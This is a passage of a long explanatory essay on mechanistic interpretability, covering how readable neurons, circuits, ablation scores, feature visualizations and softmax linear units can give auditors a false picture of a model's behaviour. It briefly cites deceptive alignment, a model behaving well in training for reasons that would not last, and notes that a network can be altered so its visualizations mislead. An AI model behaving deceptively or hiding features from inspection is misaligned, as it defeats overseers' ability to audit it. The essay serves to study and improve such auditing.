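# When a Clean-Looking Internal Structure Misleads Auditors About an AI Model's Behavior

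## What an auditor sees inside a network, and what "clean" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers try to work out which quantities a trained network computes, how those quantities combine, and which of them produce a given behavior. Part of the interest comes from AI safety, because behavioral tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that safety measures based on behavior are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training for reasons that would not last beyond it. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge how a model will behave before others rely on it, therefore has a reason to look inside.

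An auditor sometimes finds a clean structure inside a network, such as a neuron that seems to detect one topic or a few dozen components that can do a task by themselves. Drawing a conclusion about the model's behavior from that structure requires several premises, and some of them can be false even when the structure is as clean as it looks.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a running sum. Every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into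 logits, one score for each token that could come next.

Two types of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to put on each earlier token, then copies information from those tokens' streams into the current token's stream. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds some multiple of the result back to the stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research has studied, has 12 layers of each type, with 12 heads in each attention layer.

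The weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, and they stay fixed once training ends. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its variables. Readers can't make much sense of a line of code without knowing what its variables stand for, which is why so much interpretability work begins with activations.

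LayerNorm, another part of the network, recenters a vector of activations so that its average is zero, then rescales it to a standard size. The vectors (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) both become (1, −1). A small activation may therefore still be important, because a later LayerNorm may enlarge it.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, for instance that the text is in French or that a bracket is still open. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weigh three candidates. Counting any function of the input as a feature lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only what people can understand shuts out properties that a network has found and people have not. They prefer a third definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably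 devote a neuron, and concede that it is slightly circular. In their working picture each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present at strength x₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Sometimes a direction coincides with a single neuron, and that neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one feature. Many neurons are polysemantic and respond to several. *Softmax Linear Units* gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

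The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. In the simplest experiment of *Toy Models of Superposition*, a small network had to store five features in two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbor. The network has to tolerate or filter out this interference, which does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Researchers do observe polysemanticity, but superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. The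 toy network proves that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections said to carry out one task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues traced the behavior to 26 attention heads, which together detect the name that occurs twice, steer attention away from it, and copy the remaining name to the output.

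To find out whether the output depends on a component, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its activation with another value and watch what changes. Three kinds of ablation are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary because later layers may rely on the component's average, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its value on some other input, such as the same sentence with three different names.

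Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference set (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). If every sentence in the set stops just before a name, the ablation removes information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name comes next.

The choice of ablation method can decide which connections count as part of a circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. It computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The only useful information one of its connections carries is the positions of the characters. Zero ablation destroys this information, so by that test the connection is part of the circuit. Resample ablation leaves it intact, because positions are the same in every input, so by that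 test the connection is unnecessary. Both results are correct, because the tests define the task slightly differently.

The name-finding circuit is sensitive in the same way. Its published score was 87 percent, meaning that with everything else mean-ablated, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names was 87 percent of the full model's gap. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100 percent, and replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered it. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the circuit failed to match the model on many individual inputs even though it matched on average.

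### Four kinds of tidiness

People call a network's insides clean for at least four reasons.

First, a network can look clean because its units are readable. An auditor collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, finds a theme they share, and labels the neuron with it. The label may not describe the inputs that activate the neuron more weakly.

Another is sparsity of activations, meaning that on any one input most of the numbers are zero, so the list of active units is short. Some networks have this property by design. For others, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small add-on network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. A short list is easier to inspect, but it can be incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a stronger penalty on nonzero activations may make features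 look cleaner while losing information needed for an accurate account.

The weights, which are the same for every input, can also be tidy. Most of them may be zero, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), where the sparsest models keep about one weight in a thousand. Or the weights may divide the units into modules, with many connections within each module and few between them. Either pattern makes influence easier to trace, but neither guarantees that a unit or module does one recognizable job. Gao and colleagues report that concepts in their models are often still spread across nodes that also do other work, especially on harder tasks.

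Finally, a small object may reproduce the output of a large one. The small object can be a circuit cut from the model, like the 26 heads, or a separately trained stand-in such as a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. The evidence here is that the two outputs match, which doesn't show how the model reached its output.

### Sufficient, necessary, faithful

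A circuit is sufficient for a task if it can do the task alone. The test is to ablate everything outside it and see whether performance survives. It is necessary if the task fails without it, and the test for that is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts sufficiency on a scale:

score = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

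Each term is the average of some measure of performance. A perfect circuit scores 1. Ablating the circuit itself should reduce performance to the level of a fully ablated model.

Many papers call this score "faithfulness". In the stricter sense, an explanation is faithful if it matches the model's outputs and also describes the computation that produces them. An explanation can get a perfect score without being faithful in this sense, as in the following invented example.

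Suppose a model reads expense claims and answers "approve" or "refer to a manager". One pathway checks the vendor, adding 10 to a running total if the vendor is known and subtracting 10 if not. A second pathway checks the amount, adding 1 for claims under $500 and subtracting 1 for the rest. The model approves when the total is positive. The auditor has 1,000 sample claims, half of them small claims from known vendors and half large claims from unknown ones, so the totals are always 11 or −11. The auditor mean-ablates the vendor pathway, replacing its output with its sample average of zero. The totals become 1 and −1, and no decision changes. Since the amount pathway is sufficient on this sample, small and easy to read, the auditor reports that the model approves small claims. But if a $200 claim comes from an unknown vendor, the amount pathway alone gives 1 and would approve it, while the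 full model gives 1 − 10 = −9 and refers it.

A necessity test would have caught the error, since ablating the amount pathway leaves every decision in the sample unchanged. But necessity tests can also mislead, by making components that the model uses look dispensable. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the name to the output, the gap between the two names' logits fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that normally do little of this copying compensated. Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same components from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. Their circuit passed when the components were picked at random, but a deliberate search found sets whose removal made the two differ by as much as 87 percent of the original logit gap.

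A circuit that passes an auditor's tests also may not be the only one that can. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of circuit performance. An auditor who compared the circuits' connections would have inferred separate mechanisms, but the functional tests found no good evidence for them.

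### From a clean structure to a claim about behavior

Written out, the auditor's inference has four premises:

1. The structure is readable: a person can say what its parts stand for.
2. The reading is true of the model.
3. The structure covers the behavior in question.
4. All this holds on inputs that nobody examined.

Only then does it follow that the model will behave as the structure suggests.

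An unreadable structure usually does little damage, because the auditor knows there is nothing to report. For example, a neuron that responds to cats, cars and paws won't mislead an auditor who has seen all three responses. The danger arises when the auditor has seen it respond only to cats and may therefore mistake it for a cat detector.

A reading that is false of the model does more harm, because it may show no sign of error. The expense auditor's account failed in this way. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that the assumptions behind a reading usually go unstated. For example, concluding from an ablation that a pathway is the mechanism requires assuming that the intervention did not switch on a dormant parallel pathway. None of the ten prominent interpretability papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, and five offered a good score on some metric as causal support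 without stating what would make it count as such. They picked the ten by hand, so the count shows that the habit exists in well-known work but is weak evidence of how common it is.

A true reading may also leave out something essential. The name-finding circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers running in all their main experiments, and when they knocked out every one after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Their account of the heads may be right, but an auditor could not use it to rule out that something in the feed-forward layers alters the answer.

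The fourth premise concerns inputs unlike those on which the explanation was found or checked (out-of-distribution inputs). *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a circuit that explains average behavior may miss a pathway that becomes active only on unusual or adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues tested their own circuit on a mild version of such prompts. Because the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, they guessed that repeating the other name would confuse the model, and inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent, which supported their account of the circuit. But the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name now attended to the second "Mary" as well. The analysis did not explain this, because none of the sentences it was based on mentioned her twice.

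## BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the dataset

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 to turn sentences into vectors for other tasks, such as answering questions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) judged what its neurons represent by the sentences that activate them most strongly. Many neurons seemed to have a clear meaning, but when the researchers used sentences from another source, the same neurons seemed to have a different clear meaning.

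### Reading a neuron from ten sentences

BERT puts a marker token in front of every input, and the final layer's vector for this token often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. In the version Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, this vector has 768 entries, which they called neurons. To interpret neuron 221, they ran a dataset through BERT and looked at the ten sentences with the largest values for that entry. They interpreted random directions the same way, ranking the sentences by a random weighted sum of all 768 entries.

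The four datasets were 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, 203,736 other Wikipedia passages, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. On the Quora data, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about what a song means, since the sentences that activated it most included questions about songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences reported historical events and opened with a date. On the novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

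To find out how common this was, two annotators examined each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern in topic, wording or form. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or chosen at random.

| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting a pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
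| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Each dataset had only five to eight neuron sets, but the gap between 80 and 14 percent is too wide to be sampling error.

The second row of the table is the most damaging because random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, even though nobody would expect a direction picked at random to represent a concept. A readable top ten is therefore poor evidence that the network uses a direction for anything. However, this result may not carry over to the neurons inside a feed-forward layer. The "neurons" here are entries of a layer's output vector, and BERT does not apply a nonlinear function to each of them separately, as it does with feed-forward neurons, so there is less reason to expect single entries to have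 separate meanings.

### Why there was nearly always a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of English. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four datasets a sentence came from, using only the vectors. So the Quora questions farthest along a direction lie in a different region from the sentences from novels that are farthest along it. The ranges of the top-ten activations from two datasets overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons. In the rest, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other.

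This explains why the patterns differ but not why they exist, for which the paper suggests clustering as a cause. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbors and share a topic, even if the direction does not represent that topic. The paper tests this by comparing the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors in the dataset. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 for directions with a pattern and by 0.010 for directions without one. This difference fits the explanation and is statistically significant overall, but both overlaps are tiny, and in two of the four datasets the difference could be due to chance. Clustering is a plausible cause, but how much it contributes is unknown.

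The third cause is the annotators. One found 1.6 patterns per set and another found 0.56, so some of the patterns they reported probably weren't there.

A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a line in a Dr. Dre song appeared there for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these unusual sentences.

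Some BERT neurons do track the same words across datasets, though many more relationships between neurons and words hold only within one dataset. For 915 common words, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance would produce a steady trend in 2/5!, or 1.7 percent, of cases. Within a single dataset, they found a steady trend in 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. In 1.9 percent of pairs, the trend appeared in all four datasets, whereas chance would produce this in fewer than one in a million if the datasets were independent. The relationships that hold in all four mostly involve words like "can", "is" and "are", which a person looking for a theme in ten sentences would hardly notice.

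### What the strongest activations hide

The ten sentences that activate a neuron most can mislead an auditor even when they all fit the neuron's label. Suppose an auditor studies a neuron using 10,000 questions from a website and 10,000 sentences from an encyclopedia.

| Kind of sentence | Neuron's activation | Number among the questions | Number in the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about a song | 9 | 40 | 0 |
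| Opens with a date | 6 | 60 | 500 |
| Contains legal terms | 3 | 300 | 700 |
| Anything else | 0 | 9,600 | 8,800 |

The top ten questions are all about songs, although only 40 of the 400 questions that activate the neuron are. The top ten encyclopedia sentences all open with dates. An auditor who compares the two datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, will find that the label "songs" is wrong or incomplete. But the comparison doesn't reveal the legal terms, which are the most common trigger in both datasets but rank well below the top ten in each. To find them, the auditor has to look at sentences with activations around 3.

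Such moderate activations can affect behavior. If a later unit responds whenever this neuron exceeds 2, legal text will activate that unit more often than songs and dates together. But a weak activation may also be interference from superposition, which the network filters out. The top ten examples can't show which it is. This problem later led Elhage and colleagues to doubt the readability measure in *Softmax Linear Units*.

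A more varied corpus helps with part of the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its interpretations by noting that each neuron is tied to one particular next token and had top examples from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

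### Images made to excite a unit

Researchers can study a unit in an image model without a dataset by using feature visualization. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the image activates the unit as strongly as possible. This method is appealing because the result should show what activates the unit, without the other things that appear in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether these synthetic images explain how a network handles real ones.

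Their sanity check used Inception-V1, an image classifier whose last layer has one unit for each class. If a synthetic image made for the cat unit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For ten randomly chosen classes, they made ten synthetic images each and computed the rank correlation between two images' activations at each layer. They rescaled the results so that 1 meant "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 meant "as similar as photographs of different classes". The similarity between synthetic images and photographs of the same class was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

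Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would do as badly by recomputing the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained none of the classes the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled one another more than synthetic images resembled photographs of their class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the failure, though synthetic images may be less familiar to the network than any of these photographs. Even a close resemblance would not have proved much, because a synthetic image of a cow on grass could resemble photographs of its class and still mislead if the unit detects grass. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on ordinary images hardly changes.

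Real photographs that strongly activate a unit pass this check trivially, because the network processes them as it does other photographs. The proofs in the same paper also apply to these photographs. In the proofs, a unit is a function f that assigns an activation to every input. An auditor knows the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and has to predict f for other inputs. Always guessing the midpoint between the two values is never off by more than half the range, and for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

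Suppose the input x runs from 0 to 1. The function f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The function f₂ rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so an auditor who sees only these extremes can't tell them apart. But at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any prediction for that point will be off by at least 0.5 for one of the functions, and the auditor can't even say whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Small neural networks can compute both functions. The extremes fully determine the values in between only in very simple cases, such as a straight line in one variable.

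These are worst-case results. For each unit that an auditor interprets correctly from its extremes, another possible unit has the same extremes but doesn't fit that interpretation. The proofs don't establish how often training produces the second kind. In earlier experiments that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, people who had seen a unit's synthetic images could tell better than chance which of two photographs activated it strongly. This is compatible with the proofs, and the task was easy because the experimenters had picked photographs with extreme activations. Sampling the middle of the range can't guarantee a correct interpretation either, since any finite sample leaves the function undetermined elsewhere, but it does provide evidence about ordinary inputs, which the extremes don't. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

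### How practice has changed

Researchers have since automated most of the reading. One language model proposes a label from texts that activate a unit, and a second model uses the label to predict activations on texts the first has not seen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this method and also had the two models swap roles.

A label that merely fits ten sentences is likely to fail such a test, but a label that is too broad may pass. In one protocol, described in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the labeling model sees five of the twenty strongest text fragments, and its label is usually scored on five other strong fragments and five random ones. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate the weakness with a neuron that responds to dogs and cats. The label "animal" fits all its strongest inputs, so it gets a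 perfect score on a test that uses only those. Adding random inputs helps little if few of them contain other animals. When the researchers made correct labels too broad by doubling the number of inputs they covered, the correlation between label and activation dropped noticeably for 99.9 percent of units under uniform sampling, but for only 60 percent when half the sample came from the strongest activations. Of the 18 scoring methods they examined, five reliably penalized both overly broad and overly narrow labels.

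Having people test a label across the whole range of activations is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the cost at about $600 for one label on one unit of an image model. They cut the cost of a whole study from $108,000 to $720 by choosing the most informative images and combining the raters' answers statistically. They also describe an earlier method that divides a neuron's range into five bands, each with its own explanation.

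*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a unit several labels by sorting its activating texts into five clusters and labeling each one. OpenAI researchers had marked one feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", but the clusters suggested that it responds to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things. Single labels can therefore be inadequate for units other than those in BERT's output vector. The method normally uses only the top 1 percent of activations. In a side experiment, labels from the top quarter of the activation range scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Labels from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, hardly better than the 0.65 for labels borrowed from other neurons. Part of that drop is expected because the score is higher for labels whose texts activate the neuron strongly, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak activations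 are mostly noise or carry meanings of their own.

A label can accurately describe the texts that activate a unit even if the unit misses many similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, meaning an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Of 1,347 features with high readability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79 percent of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of the texts that activated the feature, so bad imitations don't explain the misses. Most readable features did well, and the test excluded rare features. But an auditor who relies on a "harmful request" feature needs to know whether it misses many similar requests, and the examples that activate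 it cannot show that.

The texts that activate a feature also do not show what the feature does to the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared these texts with the words that become more likely when researchers intervene on the same features, and found different meanings in 70.7 percent of cases. Most of these differences were understandable shifts in meaning. For example, one feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In about 7 percent of all cases, the paper found no supported connection between the two meanings.

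## Softmax linear units: readable neurons with other features in the small activations

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic designed transformers to have readable neurons, which BERT's designers had not tried to do. They changed the function that feed-forward neurons apply to their inputs, and found that more neurons looked readable and the models performed as well as before. They also found signs that the models still stored other features in small activations, which someone reading the neurons would probably ignore.

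### A function that favors single neurons

The standard function at the time was GeLU, which is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, so a neuron passes on a large positive input almost unchanged and turns a very negative one into almost nothing. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer, and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

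SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

The softmax values are positive and add up to 1, so a larger share for one neuron leaves less for the others. A neuron whose input is 3 higher than another's gets a share about 20 times as large. If four neurons have inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), SoLU returns roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The weak neurons' outputs fall almost to zero, and the strong neurons' values are roughly halved because they split the total between them. A feature that uses one neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it, so training favors putting features on single neurons.

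SoLU by itself made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts a loss of this kind, because a network that can't share neurons among features can't represent as many of them.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after the SoLU, hoping to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and the loss in performance disappeared. At sizes from 1 layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Results on seven benchmarks were similar overall, although the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

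### What LayerNorm restores

SoLU divides every neuron's value by the same number, the sum of exponentials in the formula above. Call it Z. LayerNorm does its rescaling by dividing by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion with the vector, so dividing by Z beforehand makes no difference to the result:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

The rest of the model computes the same thing with or without the softmax's division, so the division's effect is visible only in the activations between it and the LayerNorm. The factor exp(x) still amplifies large inputs more than small ones, which may be why neurons can become more readable even with the LayerNorm in place.

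The columns of numbers below show the effect with four neurons. In the first column, a feature uses one neuron. In the second, a weaker feature is spread over all four. In the third, both features are present, so their inputs add together.

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Spread-out feature | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (5, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (4.89, −0.002, 0.018, −0.002) |
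| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1.00, −1.00, 1.00, −1.00) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) |

Before LayerNorm, the first neuron's activation for the spread-out feature is 12 percent of its activation for the concentrated one. An auditor who sorts inputs by that neuron's activation would find inputs with the spread-out feature near the bottom, where the feature looks like noise. After LayerNorm, that rises to 58 percent. The two vectors are also equally long, so the next layer receives the spread-out feature at the same size as the concentrated one.

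In the last column, both features are present, so the concentrated one sets the scale for the whole vector and LayerNorm does not enlarge the rest. The spread-out feature makes the third neuron differ from the second by 2 when that feature is alone, but by only about 0.01 here. LayerNorm without SoLU would have left a difference of about 0.8. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real SoLU models similarly have two tiers of features. Features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when the neuron-aligned features are absent.

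LayerNorm can also enlarge what is left when researchers cut a circuit out of a model, but in a SoLU model this rescaling happens during normal operation.

On this account, the LayerNorm restored performance partly because it let the model use superposition again. Elhage and colleagues call the recovery circumstantial evidence for the superposition hypothesis. It is only circumstantial because the LayerNorm may also have helped for the reason they originally added it.

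### How readable the neurons looked

To measure readability, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, taking 60 neurons from each model. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it, with the activations highlighted in shades of red. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

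In the models with 1 to 40 layers, they judged about 35 percent of the ordinary neurons and 60 percent of the SoLU neurons interpretable. The gap was similar at each of these sizes, so it is unlikely to be chance. At 64 layers the figures were 33 and 42 percent, or 20 neurons against 25, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues don't know why the benefit shrank. One possibility they raise is that neurons in a larger model represent subtler concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

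A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two, so some of the improvement may come from the LayerNorm alone.

One rater found a much larger effect than the others, about 20 versus 60 percent, where the others found about 40 versus 60. When the researchers compared notes afterwards, this rater seemed less willing to ignore small activations. This is a problem for the measure because the raters saw activations after SoLU had shrunk the small ones but before the LayerNorm, so a neuron can look cleaner to a rater without the next layer receiving a cleaner signal.

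*Neuron to Graph* (2023) nevertheless relied on the result. It presents a method for interpreting neurons at scale and tests the method on a six-layer SoLU model, on the grounds that such models have more neurons that represent a single feature. The ratings showed only that more neurons seemed to represent a single feature to people who looked briefly at the neurons' strongest activations.

### The same neuron before and after LayerNorm

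Elhage and colleagues looked for the hidden features by collecting examples at many activation levels, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more of the examples collected after the LayerNorm didn't fit the apparent meaning, especially where the neuron was only slightly active.

One researcher then examined a single neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, as the two-tier account predicts. When a spread-out feature is present and no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm divides by a small standard deviation, which amplifies the "left/right" neuron's part of that feature.

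The check was informal, covered one neuron, and wasn't blinded, so the researcher's expectations could have influenced the sorting. Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to be an artifact. But the check doesn't show that the unrelated activations changed the model's predictions, since nobody ablated them.

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) tested this idea independently in a hackathon report, *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, and found no evidence for it in a one-layer SoLU model. They took the smallest 10 percent of activations before the LayerNorm, ablated the corresponding values after it, and found no group whose removal did unusual damage to the model's predictions. This is weak evidence against hidden features, because a feature spread over many neurons contributes little to any one of them. In a second,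 more relevant test, they looked at tokens where the feed-forward layer mattered to the prediction but no neuron stood out, and found that LayerNorm did not enlarge the activations there more than elsewhere. They consider the question unresolved and warn that they hadn't checked their results carefully.

Another experiment suggests that SoLU changes what a model stores even when its performance stays the same. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, connected the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another and trained only a linear map between them. The combined model did worse when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than the other way round, wherever they joined the models. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. If so, LayerNorm may not restore everything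 SoLU suppresses. But their models had only three or four layers, and they doubt that the result necessarily extends to much larger ones.

### Was it still an improvement?

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the features in small activations were essential to the model's performance and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary transformer. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and get "a false sense that one understands all the features".

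"Softmax Linear Units" still concludes that SoLU is a net gain, mainly because the researchers could now understand many features that they couldn't before. Their main example is the first feed-forward layer. They had made almost no progress there with ordinary models, but in SoLU models they easily found neurons for things like the word "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans.

Some of these readings had support beyond the top examples. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output weights show almost directly which next tokens it makes more likely. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits, and its weights favored tokens typical of such strings and disfavored common English words. The visible features can therefore be real even when others are hidden. SoLU may well be an improvement for a researcher who wants to find some features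 to study, but an auditor who needs to know that a feature is absent is in a worse position, because the neurons look like a more complete account of the model's features than they are.

Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have monosemantic large activations. A correlation that holds in ordinary models may fail in these, because a model can score well by moving other features to lower activations. The team concluded that the method was probably a poor guide for choosing architectures.

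### Testing the whole range, and giving up on the architecture

The same group changed its method in its next major study of readable features, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). They divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals, sampled examples from all of them, and had a blinded rater score each interval separately. The tokens that activate a unit strongly can differ greatly from those that activate it weakly. For a sparse autoencoder feature for Arabic script in the study, Arabic made up 98 percent of the tokens on which its activation exceeded 5, but only 25 percent of those on which it was barely active.

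Bricken and colleagues argue that mistakes about weak activations matter less than mistakes about strong ones, because a feature's effect on the logits in their one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation. This argument is much less reassuring for SoLU activations read before the LayerNorm, which may turn a small value into a large one.

A few extreme activations can make equal intervals so wide that most examples fall into the lowest one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by using the distribution of the unit's activations to divide the inputs into low, medium and high groups. A language model then ranks one example from each group using only the unit's label.

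Interventions can also test whether different activation levels carry different information. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared masking a sparse autoencoder feature completely with masking only the range of activations associated with one concept. Both suppressed the target concept about equally well, but masking only the range did less damage to related concepts and to the model's general ability to predict text. Activations outside the range apparently carried other information that the model used.

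Bricken and colleagues also gave up trying to get monosemantic neurons by making activations sparse. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings. To explain why, they imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each calling for a different next token. Training a language model minimizes the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

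- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts that token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three. The average loss is ¼ · 0 + ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82.
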